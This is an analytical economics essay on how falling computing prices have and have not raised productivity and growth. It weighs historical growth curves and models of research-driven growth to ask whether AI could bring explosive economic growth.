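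The price of computing power fell by 47% a year relative to wages in the six decades after the Second World War. No other product in the historical record has fallen in price nearly as fast. The price of electricity fell by about 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after electricity came into use.

### Putting a price on a better chip

Statisticians use quality-adjusted price indexes to estimate what buyers pay for the same performance, because this year's chip does more than last year's. The two usual methods of calculating these indexes can give very different results.

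Suppose a chip sells for $300 in both its first and second years, and in the second year the manufacturer also offers a new chip that is 50% faster at the same price. A matched-model index compares each chip's price with its price a year earlier. The old chip's price hasn't changed and the new chip has no earlier price, so the index shows no change. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on a product's features. If speed is the feature, the new chip costs a third less per unit of speed, and the index falls by up to a third.

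A matched-model index works well if sellers cut the price of old chips when better ones arrive. Intel, which dominated the market for computer processors, used to do this. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that Intel cut the listed price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about one in five of the models it launched after 2009. The official US index showed processor prices falling by just 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the paper's preferred hedonic index fell by 42% a year. Over the four years, the official index fell by 22% in total and the hedonic index by 89%.

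A rough calculation supports a large fall in the price of processor performance, though perhaps not one of 42% a year. Byrne and colleagues report that the performance of new processors rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013 and that their average listed price fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these figures imply that the price of performance fell by about 31% a year. Coyle and Hampton's slower figure of 19% for 2005–15 comes from a sample weighted towards server computers. Estimates also depend on which features are used to measure quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical specifications such as clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, the fall in their price index also slowed sharply after 2004. Clock speeds had stopped rising by then, but chips kept improving in other ways.

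An error in measuring chip prices has little effect on GDP, because most chips are parts of other products. In the following invented example, chip makers sell all their chips to computer makers, who sell computers to final buyers. Between the two years, spending stays the same, the price of chips halves and computer output grows by 50%. The last column shows what happens if statisticians think chip prices fell by only 9%.

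| In first-year prices | Year 1 | Year 2, chip prices correct | Year 2, fall in chip prices understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| Computers produced | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Value added by chip makers | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| Value added by computer makers | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| GDP | 100 | 150 | 150 |

All the progress happened in the chip factories, but the mistaken accounts credit most of it to the computer makers, who seem to have made much better computers from only slightly more chips. GDP is the same either way because it counts only the finished computers. Foreign trade is the exception, because exported chips count towards GDP and imported ones are subtracted. Byrne and colleagues conclude that their index would leave measured US growth almost unchanged. Mismeasured chip prices therefore can't explain why output grew slowly.

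The price of finished equipment could matter more, because businesses buy it as investment. Coyle and Hampton cite an estimate by David Byrne that about half of US investment in electronic equipment is measured with price indexes whose treatment of quality is backed by little or no research. But the price of a computer should fall more slowly than the price of computation. In late 2005, a desktop computer that sold for $809 contained a $218 processor. The rest of the price covered parts and services such as storage, assembly and software, which were getting cheaper much more slowly.

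### What computing added to growth

Computing can raise output in three ways. Firms that make chips and computers can produce more from the same inputs. Other firms can buy more computers, which adds to their capital. Firms can also use their computers to work in better ways, which growth accounting would record as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in their industries.

Under the share-weighting rule, the first decades of fast progress should have added almost nothing to total output. Nordhaus puts computers, software and office equipment at 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If capital earns a third of income and each kind of capital earns in proportion to its value, computing's weight in output was about 0.03% in 1945. With the price of computation falling at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year, computing would have added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual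 growth. By 2000 its weight was about 0.8%, and the same calculation gives about 0.5 points.

That second figure is probably too low. Computers lose value quickly, so they have to earn back more of their cost each year than buildings do. If the whole capital stock is worth about three years of output, and assuming computing equipment has to earn 40% of its value each year, the equipment's weight in 2000 was nearly 3%. Its contribution is then about 0.5 points using the official price of computers, which fell by 18% a year, and 1.7 points using Nordhaus's price of computation.

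The Irrelevant Investor's *The End of Moore's Law* (2020), relaying a Barron's article, describes a study by economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. US output grew by about 4.3% a year in the second half of the 1990s, and computing contributed more than 1.4 points of that. The main sources were more efficient computer production and other firms' investment in computers, while software contributed less. Growth without those 1.4 points would double output in about 24 years instead of 16.

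Computing raised growth substantially for a few years, but by much less than its own pace of improvement. If computing had earned labour's two-thirds share of income, the fall in prices during those years would have added about 40 percentage points to annual growth. It added 1.4 points instead, and computing's small share of income explains almost all of the difference.

The timing also fits the history of chips. Byrne and colleagues date the acceleration in chip technology to the mid-1990s, when Intel began shrinking its circuits by a standard step every two years instead of every three. They credit Dale Jorgenson with first drawing economists' attention to the acceleration. The research reviews that Coyle and Hampton summarise agree that computing played a major part in the faster US productivity growth of 1995–2005, through efficiency in the industries that make computing equipment and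 investment by the industries that use it. The European Union generally gained less.

The effect then faded. Using BEA data, Young (2025) reports in *Dark Matter* that TFP growth in the US private sector fell from 0.84% a year in 1987–2004 to 0.32% in 2004–21. In Britain, labour productivity growth in the information and communication industry more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, though it remained the fastest of any industry.

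Coyle and Hampton doubt that slower progress in computing caused the wider productivity slowdown. They write that the price of computation began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity growth slowed. But in their own estimates, the price decline slowed by a statistically significant amount after 2005 on three of four tests of processor performance, from 36% a year to 19% on average. If computing's share of income stayed the same, the share-weighting rule implies that its contribution to growth would have dropped by more than half just as productivity growth slowed. Graphics chips were still improving faster, but few firms used them for general computing before 2015.

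Slower progress in chips therefore remains a plausible partial cause. It can't be the only one, because even when the contribution peaked at 1.4 points, two thirds of growth came from other sources.

### Whether computers made their users more productive

Another possible answer to Solow's puzzle is that banks and shops produce much more with computers than the statistics show, in which case true growth has been faster than measured growth. Young tests this by comparing productivity with prices and sales. When an industry becomes more efficient, its prices normally fall and its customers buy more, by amounts he can estimate from other industries. If industries that use many computer and electronic components depart from that pattern, the size of the departure indicates how far official figures misstate their productivity gains.

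He finds the opposite error. For each 1% of its costs that an industry spends on such components, the statistics seem to overstate its productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. After he corrects for this, industries that use more of these components show no extra productivity growth. Across the US economy, the correction removes about an eighth of output growth between 2000 and 2021 and half of TFP growth. Cutting growth of 2% a year by an eighth would lengthen the doubling time from 35 years to 40.

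A simpler regression gives nearly the same number. Measured productivity grows faster in industries that use many computer components, but slower in industries whose suppliers do. Overstating an industry's output would produce this pattern, because it would also overstate the inputs of the industries that buy from it.

This result and Byrne and colleagues' finding that official figures understate progress in chips could partly reflect the same error, though they seem to conflict. As the invented accounts showed, understating the number of chips makes the firms that build them into products look too productive. Young's method requires that computer components affect an industry's prices and sales only through its productivity. If these industries were also changing in other ways, such as facing more foreign competition, the estimate could be wrong.

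His result also leaves most of computing's recorded contribution unchanged. Firms that buy more computers still have more capital, and computer makers still became far more efficient. But it removes the evidence of a further gain from how other firms used the equipment.

Some firms gained when chips improved in a form they could use. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), by Neil Thompson of MIT, studies this using an unexpected change in chip design. Until about 2004, each new generation of processors ran faster, so existing programs sped up without being rewritten. Then the chips began to overheat, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A program benefits from extra cores only if it can divide its work among them, and most programs at the time could not.

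Thompson compares firms whose software could use the extra cores with firms whose software could not. The move to chips with more cores surprised the industry, so firms had not chosen their software with it in mind. This makes the comparison better evidence of cause and effect than comparing firms that bought many computers with firms that bought few. Later improvements in chips raised productivity in firms with suitable software, but much less in the others.

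A comparison between firms can't show how much computing added to the whole economy, because a firm with suitable software may have gained partly by taking customers from its rivals. Even so, the study identifies one reason why progress in chips became less useful after 2004. Processor performance still rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, by the measure that gives most credit to multiple cores, but much existing software could use only part of that gain.

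### Revenue from a doubling of compute

Shulman, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, offers a single number for the whole history. Each doubling of compute, he estimates, has brought about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. As a formula,

revenue ∝ compute^0.2

Each doubling of compute raises revenue by 15% (a factor of 2^0.2), so ten doublings multiply compute by 1,024 and revenue by four. The price of a unit of compute must therefore fall by about 43% with each doubling. Shulman gives the number in passing and cites no data for it.

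Nordhaus's figures allow a rough check of Shulman's fifth. Nordhaus estimates that US computing power per hour worked rose from about one unit in the middle of the twentieth century to about 10^12 units in 2005, which is 40 doublings. Computing's share of the capital stock rose 23-fold from 1945 to 2000, or four and a half doublings. If the total capital stock per hour worked roughly tripled over that time, the value of computing equipment per hour doubled about six times. Six doublings of value for 40 of computing power gives an exponent of 0.15, or 11% more value per doubling of computing power. This measures the value of installed equipment, including office equipment and software, rather than the industry's sales, but it still suggests that Shulman's fifth is about right, if slightly high.

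AI chips have recently done much better. On the growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, spending on them rises about 1.85-fold a year while compute rises 2.5-fold, so the exponent is

ln 1.85 / ln 2.5 = 0.67

so each doubling of AI compute comes with about 60% more spending on chips. Shulman predicts a rise of this kind. As computers become able to do more of the economy's tasks, he expects the exponent to go from one fifth to one or more.

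The comparison is slightly unfair to the past, though, because AI chips are a new and fast-growing part of the industry, and some of the money spent on them would otherwise have bought other computers. Buyers are also paying for what they expect AI to earn, so their spending is evidence of demand for chips but not that the chips will produce enough to justify the price.

In a competitive market, how much output grows when compute doubles depends on computing's share of income, as it does for any input. Even a reliable exponent for revenue is not enough to work it out. If the share is 2%, doubling compute raises output by about 1.4%. If the exponent is one fifth, the industry's revenue rises by 15%, which is only 0.3% of output. More than three quarters of the gain therefore goes to customers, who now pay less for each computation, and is not counted in the industry's revenue.

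The exponent determines whether computing's share of income rises or falls, and so whether the next doubling of compute adds more or less to output than the last. An exponent of one fifth was enough to raise the share for half a century, because compute doubled every year or two while the economy took two decades or more to double.

### Why so much computing added so little

Shulman's explanation is that computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks. They surpassed people very early at arithmetic, which human brains do badly, and replaced the people who calculated for a living. A billion times as much arithmetic did not add a billion times those people's wages to output, because nothing else grew with it. When a country's population doubles, it has twice as many people for every task, and once it has built the capital to match, its output can double or more. On this view, a machine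 that could replace people in general would affect output more like a larger population does.

He adds that computers had very little total capacity compared with human brains. If one H100 matches one brain, ten million new H100s would add the equivalent of ten million brains to the eight billion that already exist. For most of their history, he says, computers had no more power than the brain of an ant or a worm, so it is unsurprising that doubling their number didn't double the economy.

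The argument about capacity is weaker than the one about tasks. By Nordhaus's conversion, a typical computer of the 1990s performed somewhat under 10^8 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^15, a billion such machines would have had the computing power of fewer than 100 brains. Yet computing supplied about a third of US growth in the late 1990s. A computer's economic value evidently depends on which tasks it can do and how well, and a count of brain equivalents is a poor guide to that. The same objection applies to forecasts that convert today's chips into a number of workers.

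Coyle and Hampton draw a less hopeful lesson from the same history. They conclude that computing power is not what holds productivity back, because firms also need software, skilled people and a suitable organisation. Only a minority have combined these with digital technology in a way that raises their productivity. Buying the technology is easier, and 53% of British businesses were already paying for cloud services, meaning computing rented over the internet, in 2020. Thompson's firms with unsuitable software lacked one of the other inputs. On this view, AI will make one more input abundant, and growth will again depend on the others.

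Extra computing also brings limited gains in tasks that consist almost entirely of computing. MIT News' *Q&A* with Thompson describes a working paper on five such areas, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. Computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these areas. But in weather forecasting, ten times as much computing makes a prediction for three days ahead only a third of a degree more accurate. Steady gains would therefore require exponential growth in computing. If compute doubled every nine months, forecasters would gain a third of a degree every two and a half years. Shulman accepts the point about weather, but replies that his argument requires only that machines match skilled people and then grow in number, not that they keep improving at a single task.

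The complements that computing lacked in the past were mostly cognitive, such as writing software, training staff and reorganising a business. An AI system that could do all cognitive work would supply these too, so their past scarcity is weak evidence about how such a system would affect output. It is much better evidence about AI that does only some of the work and depends on people for the rest. Nordhaus (2017) points out that production also requires physical complements such as energy and materials, which cheaper cognitive labour does not supply directly.

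### Computing's share of the economy

The two explanations imply different futures for computing's share of income. If past computers were held back by how few tasks they could do, the share should rise steeply as AI learns more of them. If other inputs are the limit, the share should level off or fall, because the price of computing would drop faster than firms found uses for it.

The table shows how long the share would take to rise from 2% to 10%, assuming compute doubles every nine months and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

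| Extra revenue from each doubling of compute | Basis | Years from 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Demand for computing stops growing | Never; the share falls by about 3% a year |
| 15% | Shulman's estimate for the past | 11 |
| 59% | Recent spending on AI chips | 3 |
| 100% | Shulman's prediction for AI that replaces people | 2 |

A share of 10% would still be far below the 45% that cognitive labour earned in the earlier worked example. At that share, each doubling of compute would raise output by about 7%, so a doubling every nine months would add nearly 10 points to annual growth. At 2%, the same rate of doubling adds slightly less than 2 points. Firms would need time to build the power plants and data centres, and faster growth in the whole economy would slow the rise in the share.

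Computing's share of income is now small. Information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US GDP and software is about 2%, for a total of no more than about 4%. Both figures are imperfect guides to that share, because spending on new equipment can exceed what the installed equipment earns, especially during a boom, and the equipment figure covers more than computers.

Until recently, computers' share of income was falling, as the sceptics would expect. Jones and Tonetti find that it has declined since 2000, after rising for decades. Emery-Xu likewise reports, in *The impact of Moore's law on productivity slowdown and the labor share* (still under revision), that American production uses more and more computation per worker while computation's share declines. Revenue from computing was therefore growing more slowly than the economy, even though the quantity of computing kept rising fast.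 The exponent in those years must have been below Shulman's figure of one fifth.

Spending on AI chips has since grown much faster than the economy, which would raise the share if it continued. One would have to look at what users pay for the chips' work to tell a lasting rise from an investment boom. Data-centre builders can spend more on chips for several years because they expect large revenues later, but the chips account for a larger share of output only when customers buy what they produce.

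## What the long record of output and productivity shows

Computing raised growth noticeably for about a decade, but other causes changed growth far more over thousands of years. World output once took many centuries to double. The doubling time fell to about two decades, then stopped falling in the twentieth century. If whatever caused that acceleration could return, a doubling time of a few years or less would have some precedent.

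### From centuries to decades

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the dates at which growth in world output first passed three levels.

| Growth a year | First exceeded | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | 230 years |
| 3% | Shortly after 1900 | 23 years |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate of output took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking by the same factor, a third rise would have brought growth to 30% a year around 1940, but it is still about 3%. The pattern is therefore a weak reason to expect 30% growth within a few decades.

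*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the same history as a series of steps. It fits three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) to estimates covering two million years. Output doubled at a steady interval within each mode, and each mode grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* puts the industrial doubling time at about 15 years, sixty times faster than under farming, which implies about 900 years for farming. He expected the industrial doubling time to keep falling, to about six years.

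World output has not yet doubled in six years, which would require growth of 12% a year. The latest full doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson's estimates of what comes next also vary widely. If a new growth mode were a hundred times faster than one that doubles output every six years, output would double in about three weeks. His paper suggests, weakly by its own account, that such a mode might appear within a century. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had earlier given a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. Four days before that, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had used trends in saving to put the start of very fast growth about 150 years away. With only two past transitions to learn from, it is hard to say which estimate is best.

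David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, fits one smooth curve instead. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes growth depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = c × Y^B

In a simplified version of Roodman's model, world output Y grows at the rate cY^B, where c is a constant and his preferred estimate of B is 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. At that ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. The full model adds depreciation and random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

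Roodman doesn't take infinity literally, since it conflicts with physics. He interprets it to mean that output may greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or may collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs. Accelerating growth also doesn't have to end in infinity. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow ever faster and still stay finite at every date.

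The curve is easy to check if we leave out the shocks and depreciation, because growth at any date is then 1 / (B × years left until 2047). The table compares these growth rates with historical estimates from Hanson's 1998 essay on the singularity and, for 2026, with the IMF's forecast.

| Year | Population growth | Growth per person | Total growth | Doubling time | Growth on the simplified curve |
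|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 174 years | 0.6% |
| 1825 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 54 years | 0.8% |
| 1905 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 32 years | 1.3% |
| 1995 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 21 years | 3.6% |
| 2026 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 23 years | 9.0% |

From 1750 to 1995, the curve stays within a factor of two of the estimates, but after that it gives nearly three times the actual growth rate. World output would have to double between 2019 and about 2028, growing 8% a year, to stay on the curve. Roodman's full model allows for such shortfalls, because a run of bad shocks pushes the date back, but the curve still fits worst after 1995, the period with the most reliable data.

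In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population estimates, and their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date is now close, yet the world's population is growing by only about 1% a year.

### How weak the early figures are

Nobody recorded world output before modern times. According to an earlier draft by Hanson, the economist Brad De Long built the longest series by joining standard estimates of world output to older estimates of population. Hanson then changed the prehistoric part to match newer population estimates. The early "output" figures are therefore largely population figures, so they are poor evidence of output per person.

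The table's 1750 row covers two countries and its 1825 row covers seven, and Hanson warns that the 1750 figure for growth per person is very crude. Even the early twentieth-century figures are uncertain. By Davidson's dates, growth passed 3% shortly after 1900, while Hanson estimates 2.2% for 1905, which makes the doubling time nine years longer.

Statistical skill can't make up for poor historical data. A comment, apparently by Roodman, on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* concedes that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to verbal debate. It also points out that any curve "fits" if the analyst attributes every departure from it to unexplained error. Roodman's model avoids that problem by specifying how the errors arise, but it can't correct the data.

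Critics of smooth acceleration think the data fit separate phases of growth just as well. *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before. One process could have kept speeding up, or a new mode of growth could have replaced the old one. Which explanation is right affects what to expect from AI. A single process might speed up again without any special cause, but a new mode requires a particular change in how people produce things, and growth could stay steady for centuries until that happens.

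Roodman replies that a century or two of steady growth is also hard to explain. Standard models produce steady growth mainly by assuming it, whereas accelerating growth follows naturally if larger economies find more ideas. In a plain-language account published by Open Philanthropy, he adds that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts much of the model but thinks its predicted date is too early. The commenter argues that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so about 40 years of relative stagnation should lower expectations for the next few decades. They suggest a delay of at least 20 to 40 years, which would move Roodman's median to between 2067 and 2087.

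### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson uses a feedback loop to explain both why growth accelerated and why the acceleration ended. More ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people found more ideas. Twice as many people with twice as much equipment can produce roughly twice as much even without new ideas. If they also find ideas faster, output more than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner.

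In Davidson's account, higher output stopped leading to more people around 1880. Parents in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became better off, which demographers call the demographic transition. Equipment still grew with output, but it and ideas alone could not keep growth accelerating, because each advance took more research than the last. Growth settled at a rate that depended on how fast the number of researchers grew. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year.

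The theory fits the leading economies better than the world as a whole. In Hanson's figures, world population growth rose from 0.9% in 1905 to 1.4% in 1995, and the doubling time of world output fell from 32 years to 21. Part of this faster output growth came from poorer countries adopting methods that richer ones already used. Since 1995, population growth has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points and output growth by about 0.3. The theory would predict this, although a single year's forecast is weak evidence.

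AI systems could restore the loop if they replaced people in production and research. More ideas would raise output, higher output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would find more ideas. The loop could also run much faster than before, because it takes months to make a chip but a generation to raise a person.

Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. In the forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he reports that Roodman's curve gives an even chance of 30% growth by 2043. His own theory gives no date, because the acceleration depends on automation, and past output growth does not indicate when automation will arrive.

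Most economists expected no such break. In the survey that Davidson considered the best available in 2021, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. The survey included growth rates for 1900–2000 but not the longer record, and it did not mention the possibility of advanced AI.

### What Davidson's reviewers objected to

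One economist who reviewed Davidson's report put the chance of explosive output growth at close to zero, even if AI could replace people in every task. The reviewer put the chance of explosive productivity growth higher, at about 20%, because people might respond to higher productivity by working and investing less.

People might work less as they get richer, which would slow growth. If wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 would earn nearly four times as much at 35 and might choose to retire. Working hours have fallen as countries have become richer. This is a strong objection to explosive growth in an economy where people still supply the labour. If machines do all the work, shorter human hours no longer reduce output, and the objection applies only to saving, since owners of machines might spend their earnings instead of building more machines. In Binder's calculation,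 household consumption lengthened the doubling time from 14 months to 26, which still leaves growth explosive.

The reviewer's other main objection is the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly. Davidson replied that average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so output could grow sixfold just by raising everyone to the American average. The reviewer accepted that this could delay the problem, but not for long if growth were that fast. At 30% a year, a sixfold rise takes about seven years.

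The reviewer compared extrapolating the long record to predicting a child's weight from its first year. A baby triples its weight in that year, and if it kept tripling every year, it would weigh more than a million tonnes at 18. People know this won't happen because they understand how bodies grow, and the reviewer thought a theory of economic growth likewise deserves more trust than an extrapolated curve. Davidson largely agrees, since his argument also rests on the mechanism of growth. The reviewer thought AI doing research was the best reason to expect explosive growth, because AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones.

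### Productivity since 1890

Total output grows partly because the population grows, so productivity is a better guide to whether economies are improving faster. In Nordhaus's figures for the United States, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14. With the long-run multiplier of 1.5, that pace would raise output per worker by 1.5% a year, doubling it in about 47 years.

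Productivity growth rose again between 1995 and 2005, with a large contribution from computing, and then slowed. Growth was fastest about 70 years ago, so the record does not look like a steady acceleration. It also fits poorly with the simplest form of Davidson's theory, which explains steady growth after 1900 but not a rise and fall.

Estimates for 2025 differ too much to show whether another revival has begun. Fortune (2026) reports a calculation by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US labour productivity rose by about 2.7% that year, against 1.4% a year over the previous decade. Output per hour would double in 26 years at the higher rate and 50 at the lower. But Fortune published this in February 2026, when GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 was still forecast at 3.7%. BEA later put it at 0.7%. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative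 AI adoption* gives a productivity estimate of about 1.9%, just below the long-run average.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent years with 1987–95, when personal computers were spreading through offices. Output then grew by about 3% a year and productivity by about 1.5%, while hours of work rose. Hours are now falling. A firm that makes the same amount with fewer people becomes more productive, but total output doubles sooner only if the people it no longer needs produce something else.

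### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus asks what the statistics should show if computing were about to accelerate growth. He defines the "singularity" as growth above 20% a year, fast enough to double output in less than 3.8 years. In his model, information capital (computers, software and similar assets) can cause this only if it substitutes easily for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above one.

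He simulates an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more effective each year. Although the pace of innovation never changes, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

Nordhaus first tests whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever is improving fastest, which would speed up growth. Using 89 categories of US spending since 1929, he finds a slight tendency in the opposite direction, which has lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on a small group of information products did rise as their prices fell, but not consistently enough to establish an elasticity above one.

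His six tests of production use US data up to about 2015.

| What an acceleration should bring | What Nordhaus finds | Verdict | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and he can't tell on which side | Ambiguous | None |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s and slow growth since 1970 | Negative | None |
| A rising capital share of income | A rise of almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
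| Capital rising faster than output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative | None |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than a century away |
| Hidden gains that appear as fast productivity growth in other industries | No broad gains outside information technology | Negative | None |

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity "is not near". His tests are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2014, but much weaker evidence about later decades, because both projected dates extend past trends in a straight line and those trends come from a period when computers could do few of the economy's tasks. In Cunningham's example, AI workers add only 3% to the world's effective labour in the first year. Nordhaus's indicators would barely move until a few years before output began to double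 very quickly.

The capital–output test may also predict the wrong direction of change. An economy that doubled every year would need a far lower ratio of capital to output than today's, so a slow fall in that ratio is not evidence against an approaching acceleration.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It drops the capital–output test for a similar reason, and it drops the tests of elasticity and hidden gains because no one produces regular, consistent estimates. It keeps the other three and adds new indicators, for a total of twelve. These are its ratings on 1 July 2026:

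| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of how far capital has replaced labour along supply chains |
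| Contradictory | None |

Six of the twelve indicators lean towards a transformation, but the lab sees "no decisive evidence". All the indicators that directly measure growth in output and productivity are neutral. In rating labour productivity neutral, the lab is more cautious than its director, Brynjolfsson, is in his own estimate for 2025.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates an indicator "strong" if it is above the 95th percentile of the range the lab would expect had the indicator stayed at its 2010 level. An indicator that has been rising slowly for decades can therefore be rated strong without speeding up, and both strong indicators are continuing old upward trends. Ratings also differ between editions. The lab rates real interest rates neutral instead of mild in an undated edition that calls the project the "Takeoff Tracker".

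### What happens when a workforce doubles

The argument that more chips amount to more workers relies on the claim that if a country doubled its human workforce and built the capital to match, its output would double. This is exactly true in the standard models that Davidson reviews, because long-run output growth in them equals the growth rate of labour plus the growth rate of technology.

American history gives some support to the claim that an economy can employ many new workers without slowing growth per person. Roodman reports that US population growth slowed from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth per person stayed fairly steady, averaging 1.7%. Adding the two rates gives a doubling time for total output of about 15 years in the 1820s and 29 years in the 2010s. If the economy had struggled to employ the new workers, growth per person should have been clearly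 lower in the early period.

But at 2.9% a year the population took 24 years to double, which gave employers time to build workshops and farmers time to clear land. A sudden inflow would be harder to absorb. Suppose that labour earns 65% of income and the workforce doubles overnight. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, output immediately rises by 57%. With depreciation at 5% and normal growth at 3%, ordinary saving then slowly restores the ratio of capital to output. After 13 years output is about 80% higher than it would have been without the inflow, and it takes several decades to come close to double that level. Foreign investment could speed this up. Capital would have much less time to catch up with an AI workforce that doubled every year.

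New workers also differ from AI systems that supply only cognitive labour, because people can do physical jobs too. The table uses the earlier illustrative income shares of 45% for cognitive labour, 20% for physical labour and 35% for capital. It assumes that capital has fully caught up, technology is unchanged and human workers stay in their present jobs.

| What doubles | Elasticity of substitution | Output after one doubling | Output after ten doublings |
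|---|---|---|---|
| All labour | 1 or 0.5 | × 2 | × 1,024 |
| Cognitive labour only | 1 | × 1.6 | × 121 |
| Cognitive labour only | 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 3.2 |

After one doubling, cognitive AI has more than half the effect of a doubled population, whichever elasticity is right. After ten doublings, the results differ enormously. Moving every office worker into a physical job would raise the limit in the last row only to about 10.6 times the starting level. Experience with growing populations is therefore a reasonable guide to the first doubling or so of cognitive labour, but a poor one by the tenth. We also can't use it to determine which elasticity is right, because new workers have always been able to take physical jobs too.

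## Whether more research labour speeds up productivity growth

Machines that copy themselves by unchanged methods double output at a fixed interval, and better methods would shorten that interval. In the earlier example of a machine factory and a steel mill, output doubled about every twelve months. If each machine also became 10% more productive every year, the doubling time would fall to about four months after ten years. If productivity instead grew 1.25% a year, roughly the long-run pace, the doubling time would still be about ten months by then.

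Faster invention could therefore matter as much as copying if more researchers bring faster progress. Trammell and Korinek are cautious about this, concluding that automating research would speed up the change that automated production brings but might not cause that change on its own.

### The idea-production equation

Economists usually describe research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research produces growth but steady growth requires ever more research. Its central equation is

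g_A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g_A is TFP growth, A is the level of technology, R is research effort (the number of researchers, adjusted for skill) and c is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.75, duplication limits the increase to 68%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology improves. If β is 2.4, a 10% improvement in technology slows further progress by about 20% for the same research effort.

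Taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln c + λ ln R − β ln A

TFP growth is steady only if the right-hand side stays constant. The growth of research effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ g_R = β g_A, and

g_A = (λ / β) × g_R

The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, which makes r about 0.31. If research effort grows by 4% a year, TFP then grows by 1.25% a year.

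This result depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by a thousand overnight and effort then stayed constant. Technology would more than double in the first year, but after ten years TFP growth would have fallen to about 4% and would still be falling.

### If research effort doubled every year

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the present growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year. If AI raised it from 5% to 100%, TFP growth would eventually rise about 14-fold rather than twentyfold, because the continuously compounded growth rate of research effort would rise from 4.9% to 69%. A twentyfold rise in TFP growth would require research effort to grow by about 165% a year.

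TFP growth would also take years to reach its new pace. The table shows the equation's solution when research effort starts doubling annually after a long period of 5% growth.

| Years after the change | TFP growth a year (continuously compounded) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 20% |
| Eventually | 22% |

Over the first ten years, technology would advance as far as it would have in 71 years at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth of 4% and estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require growth of around 100% a year. Solving their equation gives nearer 120%. In their conservative AI scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

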